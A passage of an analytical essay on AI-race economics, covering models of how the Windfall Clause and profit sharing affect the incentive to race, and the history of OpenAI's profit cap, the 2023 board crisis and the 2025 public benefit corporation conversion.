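| Clause, d = 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Clause, d = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When the companies like the donations (a donation enmity, d, of 0.2), the Clause cuts the risk of disaster from 60 percent to 28 percent and leaves both better off. When they mostly dislike the donations (d = 0.8), the race is slightly safer but both companies are worse off, so neither would sign. The leader breaks even when d is about 0.59.

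The last row expresses the left's objection mathematically. A company with a donation enmity of 1 values only the profits it keeps. The Clause halves what it gets from both winning and losing, so signing makes it poorer without changing its choice. A flat levy on profit has the same effect. Bova and colleagues don't single out this case, but it follows directly from their formula.

The result depends on what a loser gets when a rival wins safely. In the formula, a rival's donation is as bad as a disaster for a company with d = 1, so the Clause lowers the value of losing as well as the value of winning. But a company that loses safely presumably still benefits from avoiding disaster, and a rival's donation doesn't take that benefit away. Suppose avoiding disaster is worth 0.5 to each company and the profits are worth another 0.5 to the winner. Without a clause, winning safely is worth 1 and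 losing safely is worth 0.5, as before. If the winner gives half its profits to a charity that neither company cares about, the value of winning safely falls to 0.75 and the value of losing safely stays at 0.5. The leader's safety then rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and both companies gain by signing. So even a selfish company might race less under the Clause, provided it cares about surviving as well as about money.

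The effect depends heavily on the size of the pledge. The company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would give away a little under 10 percent, far less than half the prize. In Bova and colleagues' formula, with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and d at 0.2, that pledge raises safety from 0.40 to about 0.43. It could not raise safety above 0.44 even if the companies valued donations as highly as their own profits.

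### When companies would sign

Bova and colleagues first consider companies that decide before anyone knows who is ahead. Their base case has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 23 percent and each company has an expected payoff of 0.58. Under the strongest possible clause, the winner gives everything away, which reduces effective enmity to zero and makes the winner completely safe. Each company then gets 1 − d, which is more than 0.58 as long as d is below about 0.4.

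Fear of disaster explains only part of this willingness to sign. If the race were perfectly safe, each company would have an even chance of getting 1 for winning or 0.5 for losing, an average of 0.75, and would still prefer the full pledge if d were below 0.25. More than half of the limit on d in the base case therefore comes from how much the companies would dislike seeing each other win.

Signing becomes more attractive as a race gets more dangerous, because a company's payoff without a clause falls as competition gets fiercer, while the full pledge always gives it 1 − d. The highest donation enmity at which companies would sign rises to 0.54 with three companies instead of two, and to 0.67 with five. Both figures are above the companies' enmity toward each other, 0.5, so they would sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers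 not to deliberately make a race more dangerous, since the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

Companies could also wait until they know who is ahead, then pledge only as much as complete safety requires. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity (d) of 0.2, a pledge of 65 percent is enough, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87. For the leader, a late clause of some size is worth signing if d is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without a clause. This limit is 0.71 in the example and is always above 0.5 unless the leader is already completely safe, in which case the leader has nothing to gain from a clause.

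Bova and colleagues conclude from this that companies that signed early would have no reason to back out when they learned where they stood, but this doesn't follow for the full pledge. The late limit shows that a leader would accept some clause, but not that it would want to keep the one it signed. In the base case with d at 0.2, the full pledge gives the leader 0.8, so it would do better without the pledge whenever it could choose a safety level above 0.8 unaided, which happens in 64 percent of races. These are the safer races, so a withdrawal would add less than 20 percentage points to the risk of disaster, but the charities would receive nothing.

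Late clauses also look more promising in the model than they did to O'Keefe, who doubted that a company very close to AGI could justify signing to its shareholders. The model's result and O'Keefe's doubt are compatible if founders and shareholders feel differently about the donations. A founder might have a donation enmity of 0.2, but a pension fund, which directors have to answer to, is probably much closer to 1 because it needs the money to pay pensions.

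### Assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues ensure this with an assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only once everyone has made it. Without one, a single competitor's signature can raise or lower safety. If only the leader signs, again with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a pledge of half the prize, the same reasoning as before shows its safety rising from 0.40 to 0.57 when d is 0.2, but falling to 0.31 when d is 0.8. In the second case, the runner-up still keeps its whole prize if it wins, but losing is now even worse for it because half the leader's profits would go to causes it dislikes, so the leader has to cut its safety to stay ahead.

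Another assumption is that a disaster hurts all the companies equally, as human extinction would, or an accident so bad that governments banned the technology. But some failures would ruin only the company responsible. If the runner-up could count on 0.5 whether or not the leader's AI failed, it would be more willing to stay behind, and the leader's safety would be 0.70 without a clause, leaving less risk for the Clause to reduce.

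The companies in the model also cannot make a windfall without risking disaster, and the winner always pays what it owes, however powerful it has become. Each company chooses its level of safety only once, and only one can win. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could let companies dislike some rivals more than others, or respond to each other over time. These simplifications don't make the basic mechanism implausible, but the precise limits on d shouldn't guide negotiations.

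### Executives who choose the charities

Larks, the former equity analyst who had criticized the proposal in 2020, argued in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the Clause could make managers race harder if they chose where the donations went. Most of a company's profits ordinarily go to a wide group of shareholders, including pension funds and people who own index funds, while the chief executive may be entitled to only a few percent. If managers choose the charities, the Clause could put perhaps half of the profits under their control. They couldn't spend the money on themselves, but very rich people often have political causes, and Larks thought that for someone like Peter Thiel or George Soros a fund for such causes would be roughly as good as personal wealth.

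In the comments on *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Ben West gave a numerical example. A founder who owns 10 percent of a company normally gets 10 percent of its profits. If the company must donate half, the founder keeps 5 percent and chooses how to spend the donated 50 percent. The Clause therefore makes winning the race worth more to a founder who values a dollar of charitable spending at more than 10 cents of personal money.

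Losing would also be worse, because a defeated executive would have to watch a rival spend trillions of dollars on the rival's favourite causes. Larks added that executives tend to have a lot of money in the stock market, so they normally get some consolation when a competitor does well. The Clause would reduce that consolation by taking profits away from shareholders.

Bova and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that a donation is worth the same to a company whoever makes it. Without that assumption, the Clause can make the race more dangerous. With the same lead, enmity and pledge as in the table, the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.29 if each company values its own donations as highly as profits and rates a rival's donations at 0.9, almost as bad as a disaster. If each company minded a rival's donations as much as it minded the rival's profits, safety would stay at 0.40.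 The Clause helps in this case only if the runner-up prefers the rival's donations to the rival's profits.

Several commenters thought better drafting would solve the problem. Raemon had assumed the money would go to poor people as cash, and agreed that letting the chief executive choose was obviously bad. Misha Yagudin asked whether board oversight would help. Larks doubted it, because a board would probably stop the worst abuses but wouldn't overrule an executive who preferred funding opera to funding civil liberties. Many technology companies also have weak boards, either because the founders hold shares with extra votes or because the directors are their friends.

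West suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce the executives' incentive to race but noted that it would make the Clause less distinctive. A shareholder who already gives to charity could give less elsewhere, so the Clause would change nothing for that person.

West also replied that the chief executive would not direct the money, because O'Keefe and colleagues would send it to a trust that the company doesn't control. This is a fair reading of the proposal. Larks answered that the post was about how companies would carry out such a promise in practice. No company that Larks knew of had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose, and managers would have a lot of say over the design of any trust they set up. The disagreement is therefore about who writes the trust's rules, and nobody can settle it until a company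 drafts them.

Larks proposed naming the beneficiaries in advance and making them the same for every company. The candidates included all people equally, the United Nations and the American government. This seems right, and the model leads to the same recommendation. If every possible winner must fund the same things, the runner-up can't improve the world's charitable spending by winning. But rival companies would have to agree on what is worth funding, which is harder than getting each of them to promise a percentage of its profits.

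### Later models of profit sharing

The closest thing to a second test of the Clause comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I, and has a probability p of getting a safe system worth V. Otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both players equally. Since each player suffers the disaster whichever of them causes it, its size has no effect on the choice between going first and going second. If the loser receives a share S of the value, a player rushes to deploy once V reaches

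I / [p(1 − 2S)].

Suppose that deployment costs 10, a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 100. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys as soon as AGI is worth 12.5. But the expected benefit doesn't cover the deployment cost and that player's expected disaster losses until AGI is worth 37.5, or both players' losses until it is worth 62.5. Giving the loser 40 percent of the value raises the deployment threshold to 62.5, which removes the incentive to deploy too early. With an equal split, each player would rather wait for the other to pay for deployment.

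Tan calls this a windfall clause, but the money goes to the losing player, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would give it to the public. A payment to the loser both reduces the winner's gain and makes losing less bad. By the same algebra, a winner would therefore have to give 80 percent of the value to a charity that neither player cared about to get the effect of giving 40 percent to the loser. This assumes the donation comes out of the full value of AGI. If the winner can recover its costs first, as it could under a levy on profit, an 80 percent donation raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 22.5.

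No split of the money removes a player's distrust of its rival's safety work. In this example, a player that thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance would deploy immediately, even under an equal split and however little AGI was worth. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies whose businesses are equally valuable if they survive. The commercial leader also wins a prize worth as much as all three businesses combined. Gan sets the model up so that the companies put half their computing power into research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the companies cut research to about 8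 percent of their computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent.

Gan doesn't model a windfall clause, but the payoffs imply its effect would depend on which profits it took. Cutting the prize and the ordinary businesses by the same percentage would change nothing. Taking money from the prize alone would slow the race, so the Clause's rising rates are a point in its favour. But to bring the prize down to a quarter of the industry's value, the winner would have to give two-thirds of it to charity or divide half of it equally among all three companies. Both shares are far above the 10 percent in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. Even then, the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent, while Gan calculates that a binding limit on every company's research could bring it down to about 6 percent.

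Companies also would not necessarily stop racing if the prize became a bad one. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and beyond a critical market size they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, dividing the same resources among more companies also shifts the industry towards speed. A company in this position races because of what its rivals are doing, so a levy that makes winning slightly less valuable may not stop it.

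Companies might also stop without sharing anything. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this situation. Unlike the companies in *Racing to the Precipice*, they can watch each other and stop at any time. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where another step would raise profits by a smaller percentage than the risk of disaster it adds.

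A flat levy doesn't move that point, because it leaves percentage growth in profits unchanged. Rates that rise with profits would move it slightly. For the company with 5 trillion dollars in O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a 1 percent increase in profits would raise the profits it keeps by 0.89 percent. Information and trust matter much more in this model. If news of a rival's decision to stop arrives too slowly, or if each company thinks the other may never stop, they can race until disaster strikes. Timing also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two evenly matched companies both pause if their systems are only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but race if the gap has already grown too wide.

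## OpenAI's profit cap from 2019 to 2025

OpenAI is the only leading AI company to have capped its investors' returns and later dropped the cap. It was purely a nonprofit until March 2019, when it set up a partnership called OpenAI LP to take money from investors. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. Its founding donors had pledged 1 billion dollars, but OpenAI says that only about 130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023). In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) noted that OpenAI was also at a disadvantage because many rival laboratories belonged to cloud-computing companies and did not pay market rates for server time.

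Altman was uneasy about what investors would want in return. In Ezra Klein's interview *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021), he said that OpenAI had first asked the public sector for money and found no interest. He added that well-meaning people can do strange things when they try to increase a number forever, and that nobody building very powerful AI should have an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely. A year earlier, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, he had said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that no single group of investors should own that.

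### How the cap worked

OpenAI agreed on a separate cap with each investor. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion without a cap, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Employees' equity was also capped. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then chief scientist, compared the equity to a bond. He said OpenAI owed a finite amount and would become a nonprofit again once it had paid.

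The investment was very risky, which helps explain the hundredfold cap. Suppose an investor has a probability p of receiving the full cap, c times the investment, and otherwise receives nothing. The expected return is p × c, so the investor breaks even on average only if p is at least 1/c, which is 1 percent for a cap of 100 and about 14 percent for a cap of 7. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, as it made progress and the risk fell.

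In one respect the cap was much stricter than the Windfall Clause, because an investor who had reached it would gain nothing at all from further success. (An investor could still raise the limit by investing more, a weakness that utility regulators know well.)

The nonprofit's board also kept control of the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter came first even if they lost their entire investment, as they could if OpenAI merged with another developer to avoid a race.

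Altman did not think the cap would prevent a race. When Klein asked about the incentive to build powerful AI first, he said the structure had dealt with many of the incentives that worried him. But racing to build extremely powerful systems remained his biggest concern for the whole field, and he said developers would have to form a coalition to stop themselves. He thus conceded much of the incentive claim four years before OpenAI removed the cap.

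### From a hundredfold to single digits, and up again

In the same interview, Klein said he thought the cap was 100 times the investment. Altman replied that it had started there, had come down every time OpenAI raised money, and was in "single digits now". He was almost certainly describing the terms for new investments, not a cut to existing caps, since OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor in advance.

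Outsiders could not check this at the time because OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap in 2019. Many of the terms became public only through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* uses the court documents to describe one early stake. The other figures in the table come from testimony reported in Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

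| Holder | Contribution | Maximum return before annual increases | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | Intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, all investments to 2023 | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 |

The figures fit Altman's remark. Early investors kept a cap of 100 times their investment, while Microsoft, which supplied most of its money later, had an average cap of about 7 times. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) counted the $92 billion as profit on top of the original $13 billion, which would make Microsoft's cap about 8 times its investment.

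By then OpenAI had also agreed to let the limits grow. The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. It gave no source, but a footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board described the same annual increase for Microsoft's cap. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures at the trial, GeekWire reported. After four increases, Microsoft's cap of $92 billion would become $191 billion. A cap of 100 would reach 249 after five increases and 619 after ten.

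David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to pay out 275 billion dollars under the 2023 agreement before any excess went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's own 6.08 billion was about 2 percent of that. Another expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, disputed Schizer's view that these deals were unfair to the nonprofit, according to Local News Matters. Fair or not, the deals changed the nonprofit's incentives. Under a fixed cap, the nonprofit loses little by waiting, because the amount owed to investors stays the same. If the whole 275 billion grew by 20 percent a year, the first year of delay would add 55 billion to the amount owed. The nonprofit, which was supposed to restrain the company, would therefore have had a financial reason to make money quickly.

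### What OpenAI did while capped

In 2019, OpenAI said it would focus on research instead of commercial products and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. Four months later, it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in exchange for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Microsoft also had competitive reasons for the deal. According to GeekWire, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned the board that Google had used its own computing infrastructure to pull ahead in AI. Within six months, the partners had built a supercomputer, on which OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3.

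The cap does not seem to have troubled Microsoft. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email published by GeekWire that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud computing than from its capped investment. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft could profit from the partnership through cloud payments, a share of profits and a return on its equity. The cap did little to restrain Microsoft because it limited the company's return as an investor but not its revenue as OpenAI's main supplier.

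OpenAI soon came under pressure to sell products. In February 2021, while negotiating an investment of up to 2 billion dollars, Altman told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was 100 million dollars in revenue, according to notes kept by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told staff that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify its next investment, of up to 10 billion dollars.

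OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. Two of the nonprofit's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the launch from screenshots on social media. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging and told Altman that sooner was best. Microsoft made the 10 billion dollar investment that month and, according to Fortune (2023), would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its cap.

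Musk's side selected these documents to support its case, so they are a partial record, but they show why the cap had so little influence on day-to-day decisions. The cap limited investors' eventual returns, but OpenAI still depended on them for the next funding round, and they could ask for products and revenue before they paid. Altman's personal finances probably had little effect on these decisions because, according to Sutskever, he had no equity in OpenAI.

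### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had no vote and heard about the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Fortune (2023) noted that the structure gave shareholders little protection against such a crisis. Up to this point, the nonprofit's control rights had worked as its founders designed them.

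But the directors could not make people stay. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned along with several researchers, and most of the staff threatened to follow. By the next day Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ them. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and the equity they would lose by leaving would cost about $25 billion. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threats much more credible and "changed the calculus for us".

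Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and Adam D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Nadella had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

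The Chicago Booth podcast *Profit or Purpose* concluded that the board "ultimately was toothless". That goes a little too far, since the directors removed Altman without any investor's permission and their successors inherited the same legal powers. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in employees who could leave and in computers that Microsoft supplied. The directors could have held out only by letting the company fall apart, after which much of the staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no profit cap.

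It is hard to say how strongly money influenced the employees. Even capped equity was worth a great deal to them, but Scott also described many messages expressing loyalty to Altman and Brockman. The directors complained mainly about Altman's honesty, and also about safety procedures, so the episode was not a simple contest between safety and profit. It can't show what would have happened if the directors had tried to delay a product.

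Microsoft also had a control right that the 2019 announcement did not mention. Its investment agreement required partners who had contributed most of the money to approve any merger, dissolution or change of structure. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent, so it had a veto. One of its executives testified that it had never rejected a request. But Microsoft could apparently have blocked a merger to avoid a race, a step that OpenAI had told investors might cost them everything.

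### Comparing a capped company with uncapped ones

OpenAI, whose investors' returns were capped, released ChatGPT in late 2022, before its uncapped rivals opened their chatbots to the public. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but gave only limited access to it, and released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success. Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in 2022 but also waited until March 2023 to release it. So a cap on investors' returns, even combined with a nonprofit board, was not enough to make OpenAI slower than its rivals.

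OpenAI might have moved even faster without the cap, so the comparison can't show that the cap had no effect. The companies also differed in other ways. Google had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI was much smaller and needed revenue to raise its next billion dollars. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and were unusually worried about starting a race.

OpenAI's safety testing varied under the same cap. The company spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A year later, according to employees who spoke to reporters, it squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. The cap's terms can't explain that difference, but stronger competition might. Comparing OpenAI before and after it dropped the cap would in principle better isolate the cap's effect, but the company's rivals, products and need for money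 were all changing at the same time.

### Why the cap went

Investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control since the crisis of 2023, and OpenAI planned a restructuring to reassure them, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Its next two funding rounds made the plan hard to abandon because they put 26.6 billion dollars at risk. In October 2024 it raised 6.6 billion dollars from investors who could reportedly turn their money into debt if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 it announced a round of up to 40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which could shrink to 20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had publicly confirmed the plan in December 2024, and Fortune (2024) described the existing structure as an obstacle to raising more money.

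In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would keep control after all but that the company would remove its profit cap. Altman wrote in a letter that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies, and that serving everyone might eventually take trillions of dollars (OpenAI, 2025). He told reporters that a fully normal company might raise money more easily, but that the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

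Altman's explanation is only partly convincing. If a single company were going to win everything, a cap would keep its investors from owning most of the economy, and if many companies shared the market, none would be likely to make so much. But in that case the cap would cost investors very little, and they would have little reason to want it removed. The cap was costly because there was a small chance of an enormous profit. A company with a 10 percent chance of being worth $3 trillion, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $300 billion on average. If its investors can receive at most $330 billion in total, their claims are worth only $33 billion. A rival without a cap could raise far more money on the same prospects. Competition can therefore make a cap harder to keep, even though it also makes a huge windfall less likely.

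A more cynical reading is that the cap had never limited any investor's returns, so OpenAI gave up nothing real. OpenAI was still losing money in 2025, and no investor had come close to receiving the maximum from its profits. Hood's email and the 20 percent increases also suggest that the cap was generous. Advisor Perspectives (2025) doubted that SoftBank would get a hundredfold return on its $30 billion, or $3 trillion, because it had invested at a high valuation. But the hundredfold cap was for the first round, and later investors generally had lower caps.

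By 2025 OpenAI's value was close to the limit. Investors valued it at 300 billion, and the limit would have been 330 billion if the first annual increase applied to the whole 275 billion. By the time of the trial in 2026, they valued it at 852 billion. A second increase would have raised the limit to only 396 billion, leaving about 456 billion for the nonprofit if OpenAI had been able to pay out its full value. This overstates the nonprofit's loss, because newer investors' own caps would have raised the total, and some of those investors might have paid less, or not invested at all, had the caps remained. But it suggests that the cap was about to matter, especially to early investors such as Khosla Ventures, who Advisor Perspectives thought would gain most from its removal.

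Competition for capital therefore looks like the better explanation for the timing. OpenAI kept the cap while it cost investors little and dropped it when it threatened to cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. This is close to Hertz's prediction that owners who promise to share future gains will be reluctant once the gains arrive, although here the nonprofit's directors also had to agree. In exchange, the nonprofit received ordinary stock, which Taylor (2025) valued at about 130 billion dollars in *Built to benefit everyone* when the restructuring closed in October 2025.

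## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation

In 2024 OpenAI set out to remove both the profit cap and its nonprofit's control of the company. Under the plan it announced that December, its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in it and run charitable projects in health care, education and science, but it would have given up its control rights and kept only income rights.

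The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in a position to stop the conversion. A charity's directors manage its assets for the public, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they neglect that duty. OpenAI had registered its nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after the first news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in his state.

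### The campaign to keep nonprofit control

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, asked both officials to block the plan. Signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They argued that no sum could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to fund good works in general. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund something else. They also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid for control at all, since its new shares would only replace its existing claim on profits.

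OpenAI's main defence was that it had to compete. In a court filing, it said that all its significant competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. The signatories answered that getting ahead serves the nonprofit's purpose only if OpenAI would be a safer winner than its rivals. They doubted that it would, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. They also pointed out that investors' complaints about an unfamiliar capital structure were a reason to drop the profit cap but not to end nonprofit control.

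OpenAI separated the two in this way when it reversed course on 5 May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told Bonta that a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions".

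The campaign may have strengthened the officials' resolve, but only the officials had the legal power to stop the deal, and they had it because OpenAI began as a charity. They would have had no comparable power over a company that began with ordinary shareholders, so the episode is little guide to how to restrain Google or Meta.

### The October 2025 settlement

The conversion closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 percent.

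Taylor's figure of $130 billion for the Foundation's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and Microsoft's stake about $135 billion. Microsoft's cap was then about $110 billion, if the first annual increase of 20 percent had taken effect. The conversion therefore gave Microsoft stock already worth more than the most it could have received under the cap. As a concession, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, Fortune (2025) reported, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from it.

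The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

The Foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N, that let it alone appoint directors and replace them at any time. This control does not depend on the size of its stake, so the Foundation should be able to sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing control.

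The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the conversion on certain conditions. The main ones, from the Delaware announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are these:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
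- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or, with a few exceptions, issue shares that carry votes on directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its own rights.
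- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

These conditions are mostly about control, which the Windfall Clause does not address. But they are narrower than what they replaced. Since 2019 investors had accepted that the mission came before their returns in every decision, and now it has absolute priority only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Releasing a model a month early to beat Google could count as a commercial decision or a safety decision, and the rule means much less if the company's executives decide which it is.

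The rule also lets directors act from a desire to win, though it forbids them to act for profit. Directors who believe that humanity would be worse off if a rival built AGI first could cite the mission as a reason to hurry, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. OpenAI's charter addresses this by committing the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. Both attorneys general had the new company adopt the charter's principles. This commitment is the only part of the settlement aimed directly at racing, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and if it thinks its rivals are reckless, it will decide that none do.

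California is entitled to 21 days' notice but has no veto, and the Foundation's directors may give up the Class N shares. Bonta or a successor could still sue them for neglecting the charity's purpose, but that is a short time to prepare a case against one of the world's most valuable companies.

### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. The statute doesn't specify their relative weight. Directors meet the requirement if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and make one that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board could satisfy this test while putting profit first nearly every time.

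Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the company or, once it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the time of Musk's trial, 2 percent was about $17 billion. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the people able to sue would have strong financial reasons to favor profit. The settlement partly addresses this concern because the Foundation, a charity, is now one of the largest shareholders. But when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so a lawsuit by the Foundation would largely be against its own directors.

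A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the company's certificate requires a larger one. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under a similar law in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI.

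OpenAI could not do this as easily, because it would need the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation would have to notify California. These safeguards come from the Class N shares and the agreement with the state. Without them, public benefit corporation status would have given the public very little protection.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Let C be the combined limit on what investors and employees could receive before the nonprofit got the rest. If the company was worth V, the nonprofit's part was V − C, or nothing if V was below C. Its stake is now worth 0.26V. The two are equal when

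V − C = 0.26V, which means that V = C/0.74.

The table uses an illustrative C of $500 billion, which gives a break-even value of about $676 billion. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part now |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 78 |
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 676 | 176 | 176 |
| 852 | 352 | 222 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,300 |

The exchange left the nonprofit with more money if OpenAI did moderately well but much less if it did extremely well, which was the outcome the cap existed for. Before the deal, Not For Private Gain said that removing the cap might be a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. In the last row of the table, that reallocation is $3.2 trillion.

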